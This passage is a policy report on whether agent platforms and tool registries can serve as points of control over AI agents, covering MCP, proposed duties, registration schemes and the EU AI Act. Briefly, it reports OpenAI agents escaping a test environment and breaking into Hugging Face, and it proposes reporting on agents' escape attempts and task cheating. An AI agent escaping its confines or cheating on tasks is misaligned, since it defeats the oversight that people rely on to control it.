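# Agent Platforms and Tool Registries as a Point of Control over Autonomous AI

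## What are agent platforms and tool registries, and why might they be a chokepoint?

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools, with limited human direction. Businesses use agents to write code, answer customers and handle routine paperwork. A business typically rents a model from one company, builds the agent on another company's agent platform (a service or software product for building, connecting and running agents), and picks ready-made tools from a tool registry (a shared catalogue). Some lawyers, researchers and legislators want to place safety duties on the firms that run these platforms and registries. Their reasoning depends on what those firms do while an agent is working.

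### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when other software reads that text, finds a request for some action in it, and performs the action. Engineers call this other software the harness, or the orchestration layer. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of the tools on offer, with the inputs each tool takes.
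2. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, for instance to run the command that lists the files in a folder.
3. The harness executes the call and adds the result to the prompt.
4. The model reads the longer prompt and responds again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message for the user and no further tool call.

One user request can set off hundreds of calls. At step 2, the model has only written out a call, and nothing outside the conversation has changed. The call can delete files or move money only at step 3, when the harness carries it out, so whoever runs the harness can refuse the call, hold it until a person approves, or keep a record of it. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) calls orchestration the "action-time control plane" for this reason, and places tool permissions, approval gates and rollback there.

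The harness controls whether a tool is called, but it has much less control over what the tool then does. Codex confines its own command-line tool to a sandbox, a walled-off part of the machine. Bolin notes that this sandbox doesn't cover tools from outside suppliers, which have to enforce their own guardrails.

### Who supplies what

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's technology and media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), has one of the clearer breakdowns of the parties involved. Model developers train the model, platform providers are a separate category, system providers build finished agent applications, and tooling providers make the tools and connections. Deployers use the agent for their own purposes, and end users interact with it. The May 2026 version was the first to separate platform providers from system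 providers. The framework has no category for the registries that distribute tools to the people who install them, although registries are one of the two places where the proposed duties would fall.

One organisation often fills several of these roles. IMDA points out that a firm that builds and uses its own agent is both system provider and deployer. Some model developers also run agent platforms.

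An agent's actions can affect third parties who had no say in how it was built or used. When a human agent causes harm, the law treats the principal and the agent as the two relevant parties. *AI Agents are not ready* contrasts this with the AI case, in which trainers, hosts, developers, tool providers and users all shape the agent's behaviour. An injured third party may not know which of them to approach.

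### Four things called platforms

On a hosted platform, the operator runs the agent on its own servers. Anthropic sells one called Claude Managed Agents. The customer defines the task, the tools and the guardrails, and Anthropic runs the loop. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a session log of every model call, tool call and result, which the operator can use to reconstruct a whole run. Anthropic also sells plain access to the model, and customers who choose this write their own loop, according to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*. Anthropic therefore operates the agent platform for some customers and only provides the model to others.

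A framework, such as CrewAI, LangGraph or OpenAI's Agents SDK, is agent-building code that users download and run themselves. Its maker supplies the loop but may never see anyone use it. The controls on one company's platform also do not reach agents that run elsewhere. *Context Kubernetes* (2026) gives the example of Copilot Studio, Microsoft's hosted product, whose "governance cannot govern a LangGraph agent".

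Gateways sit between agents and tools and pass calls between them. InfoQ (2025) describes one, Agentgateway, as a single entry point where engineers can check credentials, limit the rate of requests and inspect them, whatever framework each agent uses. Those engineers usually work for the deployer, so the company is controlling its own agents, which is different from an outside firm controlling what its customers do.

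Marketplaces distribute add-ons for agents but may not run them. Kostakis Bouzoukas, a technologist who works on platform governance, compares them to "an app store for actions, not for content". *If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties* (Bouzoukas, 2026) proposes making marketplaces the main target of regulation.

The boundaries are already becoming less clear. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announces an option in which Anthropic keeps running the agent's loop while the tools execute on machines the customer controls. A statute that defined a platform as whoever "runs the agent" would have to specify whether that meant running the loop or executing the tools.

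### The Model Context Protocol

Most of these products now connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 and that now sits under the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. The application in which the agent runs is called the host. For each outside tool or data source, the host opens a separate connection to an MCP server, a program that lists the actions it offers and performs them on request. The Model Context Protocol project's architecture guide makes the host responsible for obtaining consent and enforcing security rules. The host keeps the full conversation, and each server receives only what it needs for its own task. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported in July that developers download the main MCP software kits close to half a billion times a month, though downloads are a poor count of users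 because one company's build system may fetch the same kit many times a day. The version released that month puts the tool's name in the header of every web request, so a gateway can allow or block a call without reading the body. The inputs are in the body, so a gateway that read only headers could detect a call to a payment tool but not the amount or the payee. Nobody operates MCP itself, and anyone may build on it without permission, so a legal duty would have to fall on the firms that run hosts, gateways, servers or catalogues.

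### Three meanings of "registry"

People who write about agents use "registry" to mean, roughly, a display of what is on offer, a directory for looking up how to reach someone, or an official record of who owns what.

Tool registries list tools that agents can use. The official MCP Registry, a catalogue of publicly available servers, opened in preview in September 2025. Other companies can copy its entries into their own marketplaces or into private lists for their staff. The Model Context Protocol (2025) project explained at the launch that entries are self-reported and that maintainers remove spam, malicious code and impersonators after users flag them. The registry stores only descriptions. Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues (2025) note in *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* that the code is stored in older package registries such as npm and PyPI, which the MCP Registry relies on for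 code security. Other catalogues, such as ClawHub, the marketplace for the OpenClaw agent, list skills. Skills are packages of instructions, sometimes with code, that tell an agent how to do a task.

Operators of such catalogues can choose how closely to check something before listing it. *AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) places npm and PyPI at the open end, with light checks before publication, and Apple's App Store at the strict end, with manual review. App stores can also disable a malicious app remotely. The paper also describes the left-pad incident, in which the removal of one trivial package from npm disrupted thousands of projects. The incident illustrates how much can depend on a single catalogue.

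An agent directory is like a phone book. It helps people and programs find and identify agents, but it doesn't supply tools. Under Agent2Agent, a protocol from Google, an agent's operator publishes a small file at a fixed web address. The file states what the agent can do and how to log in to it. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID is a directory in which a company records its agents and sets their access rights.

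Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, proposes a public, government-run register that ties each agent to an accountable person or business. Her model in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) is company registration, which makes a company suable by putting on file its name and an address where a claimant can serve papers. If the law also required anyone dealing with an agent to check its registration, revoking the registration would work as an off-switch, because the agent could no longer do business. Hadfield finds no AI-specific register of any kind in the United States. The European Union requires registration for certain high-risk AI systems, but according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), most agents probably fall outside that requirement. The MCP Registry helps developers find tools, but a listing there doesn't identify anyone whom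 a person harmed by an agent could sue.

### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a small bookkeeping firm builds an agent to pay its clients' suppliers. The firm uses a hosted platform and selects a model from an AI laboratory. It gets a payment connector from a public registry. The connector is an MCP server that matches invoices against the supplier ledger and sends transfers to the bank.

An invoice for $4,000 arrives by email. The platform passes the text to the model, which requests a ledger check. The platform makes that call through the connector and returns the result, which shows a known supplier with an outstanding order for that amount. The model then requests a transfer, naming the sum and an account number. The platform executes this call too, the bank moves the money, and the model reports that the invoice is paid.

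| Party | What it supplies | How it could stop a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer (the laboratory) | The model that reads the invoice and requests the transfer | Train the model to refuse; cut off the account |
| Hosted platform | The loop, the servers, the log | Block the call; hold it for approval; halt the agent |
| Tool registry | The listing through which the firm found the connector | Refuse or remove the listing |
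| Tool maker | The payment connector | Reject the request; switch off the server |
| Deployer (the bookkeeping firm) | The task, the bank credentials, the limits | Require sign-off above a set sum; withdraw the credentials |
| Online service (the bank) | The account and the transfer | Decline or delay the transfer |
| Third party (the supplier) | The invoice | None; it can only complain afterwards |

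Removing a connector's listing from the registry stops new firms from finding it there. But the bookkeeping firm is already connected, and the registry never held the connector's code, so the payments continue until someone else intervenes.

Who is best placed to intervene depends on what has gone wrong. A fraudster may have sent an invoice in the real supplier's name with a new account number. In that case every party in the chain is honest, and the bank may be the most likely to notice. Alternatively, the connector may be malicious. Bouzoukas imagines a finance team that installs an add-on to reconcile invoices and notices nothing wrong for a week, then hears from a supplier whose confidential attachment has leaked. The team has no record of which add-on sent it. The bookkeeping firm may also be dishonest and use the agent to pay fake invoices with its clients' money, in which case safeguards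 controlled by the firm, as deployer, won't protect those clients.

### The chokepoint argument

A chokepoint is a stage that much activity must pass through and that few parties control. AI policy already has one well-known candidate, the companies that rent out computing power. *Beyond Training* (2026) traces that line of thought from Egan and Heim, who argued that the United States should make compute providers identify their customers for advanced AI development much as banks do, to later work that casts the same providers as record-keepers and enforcers. For agents, the argument moves up a layer. Governments need not regulate models directly, Bouzoukas writes, and can concentrate on "the distribution layer that grants executable capabilities to agents". Put generally, it runs:

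1. Agent platforms are far fewer than deployers.
2. Platform operators see more of what agents do than model developers see.
3. Therefore a safety duty on platforms achieves more per party regulated than the same duty on deployers or on model developers.

The first premise favours platforms over deployers, but not over model developers, who may be fewer still. The second favours platforms over model developers, but a deployer may know more than either, as the bookkeeping firm knows its suppliers. The case for platforms is therefore a compromise, and it holds only if being fairly few and having a decent view together matter more than being the fewest or knowing the most. The second premise is also less obvious than it sounds, because in the loop that Bolin describes, each new request to the model includes the results of earlier tool calls.

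For the chokepoint argument to hold, the same firm must be one of only a few and be able to see what agents do. The operator of a hosted platform may well have that visibility. The maker of a popular framework could be one of very few and still see nothing, and a registry operator knows which tools it lists but not what any agent does with them. Evidence that a handful of frameworks dominate the market would therefore not show that anyone can monitor what agents do.

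The operator must also be able to recognise a harmful action when it sees one. The hosted platform's log contains the $4,000 transfer and the account number, but the operator can't tell a payment on a forged invoice from an honest one unless it has another source for the supplier's true account. If its duty is to prevent the payment and not merely document it, the operator must recognise the forgery before step 3 of the loop.

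Blocked activity can also move to a route without the block, which is called displacement. For example, a user can run the agent on a self-hosted stack, meaning machines and software they control. The same problem arises for control through compute. *Beyond Training* cites Alexander's objection that highly capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make control through a few cloud providers partly obsolete.

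A rough calculation shows how these conditions combine. The duty prevents *s* × *d* × (1 − *m*) of the harm, where *s* is the share of harmful agent activity that passes through the regulated platforms, *d* is the fraction of it that operators recognise and stop in time, and *m* is the fraction of stopped activity that succeeds by another route. With invented values of 60 per cent for *s*, one half for *d* and one third for *m*, the duty prevents 20 per cent of the harm. Because the three factors multiply, a low value for any one of them keeps the total low, however high the others are.

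Measuring harm prevented per party regulated can also mislead, because a duty can score well on it while preventing less harm overall. If five platforms bear the duty in that calculation, each accounts for four percentage points of prevented harm, for a total of 20%. A duty on 100,000 deployers that prevented half the harm would score far worse per party, even though it would leave much less harm unprevented.

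## What duties have been proposed for them?

Some of the most detailed proposals for regulating agents would bind parties other than the firms the chokepoint argument is about. Bouzoukas would put duties on marketplaces for agent add-ons. A European proposal would bind whoever assembles a general-purpose agent, and a bill in the US Senate would bind those who offer agents to consumers. Several other schemes would register agents so that a person harmed by one can find whoever is behind it.

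### Minimum duties for marketplaces

Bouzoukas is concerned with agent extensions, meaning add-ons that let an agent take new actions with its user's own access to files, email or accounts. When something goes wrong, he argues, a marketplace should be able to answer four questions from its own records:

- What ran?
- What access did it have at the time?
- What did it change?
- When did it stop?

The finance team in his example, whose supplier's attachment leaked, could answer none of them, and neither could the marketplace. To make answers possible he proposes six duties:

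1. Verify who published each extension and track its versions, so that a publisher can't hide behind a fresh upload.
2. Have each extension disclose in plain language what it can access and do, and give it only the permissions it needs.
3. Restrict sensitive actions from the outset, and stop an extension from making many risky changes in quick succession.
4. Give users a readable history of what ran, what access it used and what it changed.
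5. Keep a kill switch that actually stops an extension from running.
6. Remove abusive extensions within a stated time and notify the users affected.

The marketplace would also publish the share of its extensions that have verified publishers and clear disclosures, and how long it usually takes to disable and remove a bad extension. Marketplaces could game these figures, so Bouzoukas wants independent reviewers to check samples against the underlying logs.

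The duties would apply to any marketplace that distributes extensions, whatever its size. He proposes enforcing them mostly through existing consumer protection law, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general administer in the United States. Governments could also write the duties into their purchasing contracts. He doesn't propose a specific fine.

A marketplace can check publishers and publish disclosures using only its own listings. Keeping an activity history and providing a kill switch are much harder, because both depend on the machine where the extension runs. Apple's remote disabling works because Apple also controls the phone's operating system. The official MCP Registry holds only descriptions of servers, so it has no record of what a server has done and no way to stop one. To comply, such a registry would have to collect activity records from every application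 that uses its listings, and it would then hold a sensitive archive of what thousands of companies' agents had done. Bouzoukas writes that smaller marketplaces can implement the duties he proposes. That is plausible for signatures and disclosures, but the full set is better suited to a marketplace whose owner also runs the agents.

### A European regime for "base agents"

The EU's AI Act regulates AI models and AI systems separately. A company that provides a general-purpose model must document it, comply with copyright law and inform the businesses that build on it. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the company must also evaluate it, assess and reduce those risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. An agent normally counts as a system, so a company that builds one by adding tools, memory and planning code to somebody else's model seldom takes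 on these duties.

Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, consider whether some of those companies should have duties. They imagine a category of "base agents", which, like general-purpose models, can be built into many different products. One example is a "person evaluator" that employers, universities and hospitals could all plug into their selection procedures. Another is a coding agent that writes, tests and installs security updates on laptops and tablets worldwide. A third is an orchestration agent that assigns tasks to a fleet of specialised agents and supervises their work.

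Under Hacker and Holweg's proposed regime, the company that assembles a model into a base agent would become the provider of a "GPAI agent" (general-purpose AI agent). Its duties would be comparable to a model provider's, but adapted to cover how safely the agent uses tools, the limits of its autonomy, and how the consequences of one action affect later steps. Assembly alone would trigger these duties, even if the agent had harmed no one. Hacker and Holweg do not set out a separate penalty. An agent platform that ships a ready-made general agent would probably qualify as a provider, but one that only supplies components might not, since its customers do the assembling.

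Their main argument for the regime is efficiency. If thousands of businesses use the same base agent, its assembler can deal with a risk once, instead of each business dealing with it separately. The code around the model can also create risks, because it determines which tools the agent can reach and how much it can do without approval. The Act also has gaps. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose above about 10²³ floating-point operations of training compute, and the presumption of systemic risk begins at 10²⁵. An agent built on a small specialised model can fall below both thresholds and still do a lot of damage with its tools. The coding agent that installs updates also matches none of the uses on the Act's high-risk lists, so the stricter rules for systems don't apply to it either.

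One argument against the regime is that most of the risk comes from the model. An agent usually uses abilities the model already has, and the developers of the most powerful models must already anticipate what agents will do with them, so new duties would duplicate existing ones. A builder who changes the risks substantially might count as a new model provider under current law, although the EU's highest court has yet to settle that. Many of the companies that build agents are small and would struggle to comply with more rules. EU laws on cybersecurity and product liability also cover some of the same harms.

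The duplication argument is weakest where only the assembler knew the fact that mattered. The developer of the bookkeeping firm's model can test whether the model generally accepts forged invoices, but it doesn't know that whoever assembled this agent let it send money to any account number without approval. The argument also doesn't apply to agents whose models are too small to fall under the systemic-risk duties.

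Hacker and Holweg nevertheless conclude that there is "no major urgency for regulatory reform at the present moment". They see the base agent as more a theoretical category than an observed one, and suggest revisiting it when the Commission reviews the Act.

The paper's abstract calls for "a fundamental shift in oversight toward the orchestration layer", but its proposed changes to the AI Act and contract law put no new duty on agent platforms as such. Under its three amendments to the AI Act, deployers in high-risk fields would have to review their agents at set intervals and document the results. A deployer who redirects a general agent to a high-risk use, such as medicine, would take on a provider's duties, and model developers would have to give that deployer the information needed to comply. The changes to contract law include a list of transactions that no agent may conclude without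 heightened safeguards, such as those above €1 million. A "traffic light" would show other parties how much authority an agent has.

### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a discussion draft of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) in June and introduced the bill in July as S. 5051. The initials stand for Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer. Much of the bill is about competition. It would let consumers send an agent of their choice to a large shop, social network or financial service, and require the service to admit that agent.

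"Platform" therefore has a different meaning in this bill, which covers the online services that agents visit. Under the June draft, a service qualifies if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. A qualifying service must maintain an interface through which an agent can do what its user could do, on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Goodman (2026) gives the example of Amazon in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*. A customer could appoint her own agent to shop there, and if she chose Amazon's Alexa, it would have to serve her interests rather than Amazon's.

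The duties of care fall on agents and their providers. A provider is anyone who "operates or offers" an agent that a user has authorised to deal with one of these large services. Senator Warner's office (2026) argues that an agent with access to someone's email, shopping accounts and credit cards must behave in a "fiduciary-like manner". A fiduciary is a person, such as a trustee, whom the law requires to put someone else's interests first. In the June draft, the provider must register with the FTC before its agent uses the interface, and the agent must then:

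- protect the user's data, and never use it for advertising or sell it;
- avoid benefiting itself at the user's expense, causing the user foreseeable harm, or departing from the user's instructions and reasonable expectations;
- act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person;
- keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request;
- pass its authority to another agent only with the user's express permission, and only if the other agent is under the same duties.

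No contract or consent form can waive these duties. The FTC may let providers register by attesting to their own compliance, and it or a certification body then has 180 days to evaluate the registration. Certification creates a presumption that the provider complies, which the FTC can rebut with evidence.

If a provider or its agent breaks the duties, the FTC can deregister the provider. It can also treat the violation as an unfair or deceptive practice, and when it sets a fine, it must count each affected user as a separate violation. An online service can refuse an agent whose provider hasn't registered, whose user has withdrawn consent, or that repeatedly facilitates fraud. If the service refuses an agent under its own security standards, it must report its reasons to the FTC and give the provider 14 days to fix the problem. The refusal can also be appealed.

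The bill's reach over agent platforms depends on the words "operates or offers". A company that sells a shopping agent to consumers plainly offers one. If a hosted platform runs that agent on its servers, the platform may also operate it, and both companies might then have to register. The definition seems to exclude the maker of a downloadable framework, but it covers a user who runs an agent for herself, so a hobbyist with a shopping agent on her own laptop would have to register with the FTC before using the interface. The bill also leaves an obvious way around registration. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, points out that the bill doesn't address an agent that controls the user's browser and visits a site as though it were the user.

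Goodman, who teaches law at Rutgers, doubts that the technology is ready for these duties. Nobody can yet produce reliable records of why an agent did something, and when several agents interact it may be impossible to trace a bad outcome to one of them. Her objection is weaker against the record-keeping duty, because the draft asks for records of actions, which hosted platforms already log. It is stronger against the duty of loyalty, because the log of an expensive hotel booking would look the same whether the agent had misread its user's taste or favoured a business partner. Goodman also questions whether the FTC is independent enough to run the register, now that the Supreme Court, in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), has upheld the president's power to dismiss commissioners.

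The duties protect the user and leave everyone else largely unprotected. An agent that carries out a dishonest user's instructions doesn't breach its duty of loyalty. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the bill doesn't say who bears the loss when an agent acts without authority. The draft addresses harm to businesses and government from fraud, misuse or mistakes only by setting up a working group to develop proposals.

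Warner introduced the bill on 21 July 2026, and the U.S. Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee the same day. OpenAI disclosed that day that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Warner cited the attack when he presented the bill, but the duties would hardly have applied to it, because no consumer had authorised those agents to deal with an online service. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the bill as pending in committee. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, has also announced a bill to make technology firms liable for attacks by AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

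### Registering and identifying agents

Werbach (2026) argues in *Agents, Inc* that courts can't apply the law to an agent's actions until they know who is responsible and whether that person can pay, a problem the Warner bill leaves open. He proposes three tiers of registration. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration gives it a defined legal status and gives those behind it legal protections, with limited liability as the incentive to register. Full registration requires a surety bond, which guarantees payment if a claim succeeds, and a contract that sets out how to resolve disputes. The register would run on a blockchain.

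Registration under this scheme would be voluntary. Werbach expects the protections to attract participants and the resulting information to make agents insurable, so that the system could sustain itself without a government mandate. He borrows his sanction from company law, where a court can "pierce the veil" and hold owners personally liable if they abuse the company form. But a fraudster has little use for limited liability and good reason to stay off the register. Limited liability could also reduce what an honest operator's victims can recover, and only the top tier requires a bond to offset this.

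Identification can also come without a new legal status. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, argue that current tools for managing agents' risks are largely insufficient, and their proposals include agent identifiers and incident reporting. Hadfield, one of the co-authors, took part in a more concrete design the following year. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe the outcome of a workshop in August at which 25 people from universities, AI companies and standards bodies worked out how an agent could carry something like a licence plate:

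1. The agent registers with a third-party registry, which records the person or company responsible for it and issues a pseudonymous identifier.
2. Anyone who deals with the agent decides how much to check. A shop might ignore the identifier, while a bank might ask the registry for the agent's profile, including who it acts for, what it may do and which model it runs on.
3. If the agent causes harm, the injured party can use legal process to obtain the name behind the identifier.

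The identifiers must still work when software copies itself, splits into versions or merges, so the registry would need to track each agent's descent. The workshop's scheme is considerably more modest than the government-run register Hadfield has proposed elsewhere, because it needs no legislation or public body. It depends on counterparties choosing to ask for identification. Hadfield and colleagues also warn that strict limits on access to payment systems could drive agents towards cryptocurrencies.

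Other designs try to make the identity harder to fake or give it more legal force. *Agent Identity Registry* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, ties each identity to a key inside a physical chip, so creating a thousand false identities means buying a thousand devices. It divides policy, registry operation and retail registration among separate organisations, as the domain name system does. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a register that ties each agent to a legal person and uses software to check the agent's actions against machine-readable legal terms while it runs.

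Hadfield and colleagues propose a form of reporting called "model deployment cards", which AI companies might publish every quarter. The cards could cover misuse, incidents reported to the police, agents' attempts to escape their confines, and how often agents cheat on tasks. They expect one company's example could shame others into following. The cards are meant for model developers, but a hosted platform may hold much of the same information about the agents it runs.

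### Six kinds of duty

The proposals combine six kinds of duty: knowing the customer, screening, logging, limiting permissions, stopping agents and reporting. These duties have quite different effects when applied to the agent that pays the bookkeeping firm's suppliers.

A know-your-customer duty would require the hosted platform to check who owns the firm before running its agent, and the registry to check who published the payment connector. Some proposals would have computing providers make similar checks. If the firm pays fake invoices with its clients' money, the clients can find out whom to sue, and that prospect may deter the owner. The check would not identify an outsider who emails a forged invoice, because he is not a customer of the platform or the registry.

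To screen connectors and transfers, the registry could inspect the connector before listing it, and the platform could inspect each transfer before executing it. Inspecting a connector once takes much less work, but its maker can change it afterwards, which is why Bouzoukas wants marketplaces to track versions. The platform's main advantage as a point of control is that it can block a call, yet among these proposals only *Law at the Speed of AI* includes a check on each action as the agent runs.

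A log would show that the agent read the $4,000 invoice, checked the ledger and sent the money to a particular account. After a fraud, the firm could use it to find which payment to dispute and where the money went. The platform's log may be less useful if the connector is malicious, because it records only what the platform sent to the connector and what came back. The connector runs on its maker's server and could forward a copy of every invoice to someone else without the log showing it.

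Permission limits are probably the best protection against the forged invoice. The firm could allow the agent to pay only accounts already in the ledger and require a person to approve any new one. The changed account number would then hold up the payment even if the platform didn't recognise the forgery. Real suppliers change banks too, so someone would occasionally have to phone one to check. A dishonest firm could loosen the limits, so they protect clients from such a firm only if the platform or the law sets a minimum.

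Because the firm has already installed the connector, stopping the agent requires someone to block the connector in the software that calls it, halt the agent itself, or withdraw the agent's access to the bank. Removing the connector from a catalogue is not enough. Under the Warner bill, the bank could refuse the agent in some circumstances, but it is a covered platform only if it has more than 50 million US customers. Halting the agent abruptly is also risky. If the agent has sent half of a batch of payments but not yet updated the ledger, the firm may pay some suppliers twice when the agent restarts.

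Reporting mostly helps other potential victims. When one firm discovers that the connector leaks invoices, the marketplace can warn the other firms that installed it, if it knows who they are. Reports may also help a regulator see that several small complaints have the same cause. With the forged invoice, there may be nothing to report until the real supplier asks why it hasn't been paid.

Only screening, permission limits and stopping an agent can prevent a particular payment. Identification, logs and reports help by deterring misuse, supporting compensation and warning others, so a proposal made up mainly of those duties may be worthwhile but block very little.

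| Proposal | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Sanction | Kinds of duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouzoukas: marketplace duties | Marketplaces for agent extensions | Distributing extensions that act with a user's access | Consumer protection enforcement; loss of public contracts | Knowing the publisher, limiting permissions, logging, stopping, reporting |
| Hacker and Holweg: base agents | Whoever assembles a general-purpose agent | Assembling it | No separate penalty set out | Screening before release, limiting permissions, reporting |
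| U.S. Senate: AI AGENT Act | Providers of users' agents; large online services must admit the agents | An agent's use of a large service's interface | Deregistration; fines counted per affected user | Registration, limiting permissions, logging, stopping, reporting |
| Werbach: tiered registration | Those who choose to register agents | Registering, with requirements that rise by tier | Loss of limited liability; claims on the bond | Knowing who is responsible |
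| Hadfield and colleagues: agent IDs and deployment cards | Agents' principals and AI companies, voluntarily | A counterparty's request for ID; the end of each quarter | Refusal by counterparties; social pressure | Knowing who is responsible, reporting |

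## What does the law already require of them?

In the European Union and the United States, operators of agent platforms and tool registries have legal duties under general laws on AI, product safety, online hosting and consumer protection, but neither jurisdiction has a law specifically for these services. An operator's duties depend on its role under each law, and an agent platform often doesn't fit clearly into any of the roles these laws define.

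### The AI Act's three roles

The EU's AI Act divides duties among model providers, system providers and deployers. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an agent normally counts as a system because it usually has an interface, which belongs to a system and not to a model. The Act's definition of a system also includes software whose decisions can "influence physical or virtual environments", which fairly describes tool calls. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) finds that an agent meets every element of the definition, although the Act never defines "agent".

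| Role | Duties for an ordinary agent | Further duties if the agent is high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider: develops a general-purpose model | Document the model and inform those who build on it; manage systemic risk if the model is powerful enough | None specific to the agent |
| System provider: develops the agent, or has it developed, and releases it or puts it to use under its own name | Tell people they are dealing with an AI; avoid prohibited manipulation | Manage risks, build in logging and human oversight, test accuracy and security, register the system, report serious incidents |
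| Deployer: uses the agent under its own authority | Avoid prohibited uses | Follow the instructions, appoint human overseers, keep logs for at least six months, stop and report if a risk appears |

The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI has applied since 2 August 2026. Most of the Act's requirements for agents are in the right-hand column, so a platform operator mainly needs to know whether it is the system provider and whether the agent is high-risk.

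National market surveillance authorities usually enforce the system rules, but the Commission's AI Office does so when one company makes both the model and the agent. The AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025 for all its work on AI. In serious cases, an authority can have a system withdrawn and can ask online intermediaries to cut off the interface people use to reach it, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026). This power uses intermediaries as a chokepoint, but only after a regulator has found the problem.

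### When the platform is the provider

A platform operator that sells a finished agent under its own brand is that agent's provider. If it sells only tools for building one, the customer who builds the agent and puts it to use is probably the provider. The bookkeeping firm built its own agent, so it would be both provider and deployer, and the platform would be only its supplier.

But a hosted platform that bundles a model, a loop and a chat window is arguably already selling a general-purpose AI system, which the customer only configures. The boundary matters a great deal to platforms, and the Commission is still preparing guidelines on how responsibility passes along the supply chain.

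Under Article 25 of the Act, a company can also become the provider of a system that someone else built. This happens when it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The last is the most likely with agents. For example, if an employer takes a general office agent from a platform and has it rank job applicants, the employer becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties, because recruitment is a high-risk use.

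Under amendments that the EU adopted in June 2026, the original provider must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. However, Gardhouse and colleagues point out that it owes none of this if it has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. Every platform will want that exclusion in its contracts. An employer that adapted the system for such use anyway would have all of a provider's duties but no right under Article 25 to the information it needed to meet them.

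### Why general-purpose agents usually escape the high-risk rules

An agent is high-risk if it is a certain type of regulated product or a safety component in one, or if its intended purpose falls within one of eight listed areas, such as recruitment or education. Paying invoices isn't on the list. Nannini and colleagues classify an accounting agent much like the bookkeeping firm's as high-risk only if it also assesses people's creditworthiness.

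A general-purpose agent is harder to classify because the same agent could pay invoices and rank job applicants. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a provider presents its system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended and the system as high-risk. This would apply even if the provider never had a particular listed use in mind. Excluding those uses in the terms of service wouldn't help a provider that advertised them.

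A general-purpose agent can therefore avoid these rules if its provider clearly excludes the listed uses in everything it publishes, but being general isn't enough on its own. A careful platform operator can easily make this exclusion, and then doesn't have to help customers who ignore it. The guidelines are still a draft and won't be binding even when final, since only the EU's highest court can interpret the Act authoritatively.

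Dividing an agent into parts is a less effective way to avoid the high-risk rules. The draft guidelines treat the whole arrangement as one system when agents feed data into a decision-making system and their output influences the decision, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026). A platform's research agent could therefore become part of a high-risk hiring system if an employer connected the two.

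This has little practical effect for now, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed areas and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. Nannini and colleagues doubt that every high-risk agent could comply even then. They conclude that an agent whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways can't currently meet the Act's requirements, because its provider must distinguish planned adaptation from a "substantial modification" of the system.

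### The "many hands" criticism

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's three roles don't match the way companies build agents. They describe a "many-hands problem", in which responsibility, control and knowledge are spread among so many parties that none sees the whole risk. A model developer can't foresee every combination of tools its customers will connect, and those customers depend on the developer's account of what the model can and can't do. Under the Act, the parties are supposed to close this gap by passing information down the chain, but documents alone don't let a deployer monitor or override what the agent does.

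The toolmaker is their hardest case. The company behind the payment connector provides neither a general-purpose model nor an AI system, so it has no role under the Act. When an agent is high-risk, its provider is supposed to obtain what it needs from toolmakers by contract, and the AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these contracts. The bookkeeping firm's agent isn't high-risk, so the Act doesn't require even that contract. A registry that only lists the connector is even further from the Act's requirements.

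Incident reporting has a similar weakness. A provider must report a serious incident once someone establishes a causal link to its system. With agents, finding that link may take a long investigation, because the model, a tool and the deployer's settings can each contribute to the same incident, and different companies hold the evidence.

The European Commission replies that the existing definitions "are sufficient to cover AI agents", although it calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". This doesn't really answer the criticism, because an agent can fall within the Act while the maker of a tool it uses and the registry that lists the tool remain outside it.

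Nannini and colleagues offer a better reply. They read the AI Act together with eight other sets of EU rules, including those on data protection, cybersecurity and liability. They say a provider should list everything its agent does to the outside world, along with the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects, then work out which laws each item triggers. A toolmaker with no role under the AI Act may well have one under another law. How far this approach makes the existing framework adequate depends on what those other laws require of toolmakers, platforms and registries.

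### Security flaws, defective software and illegal listings

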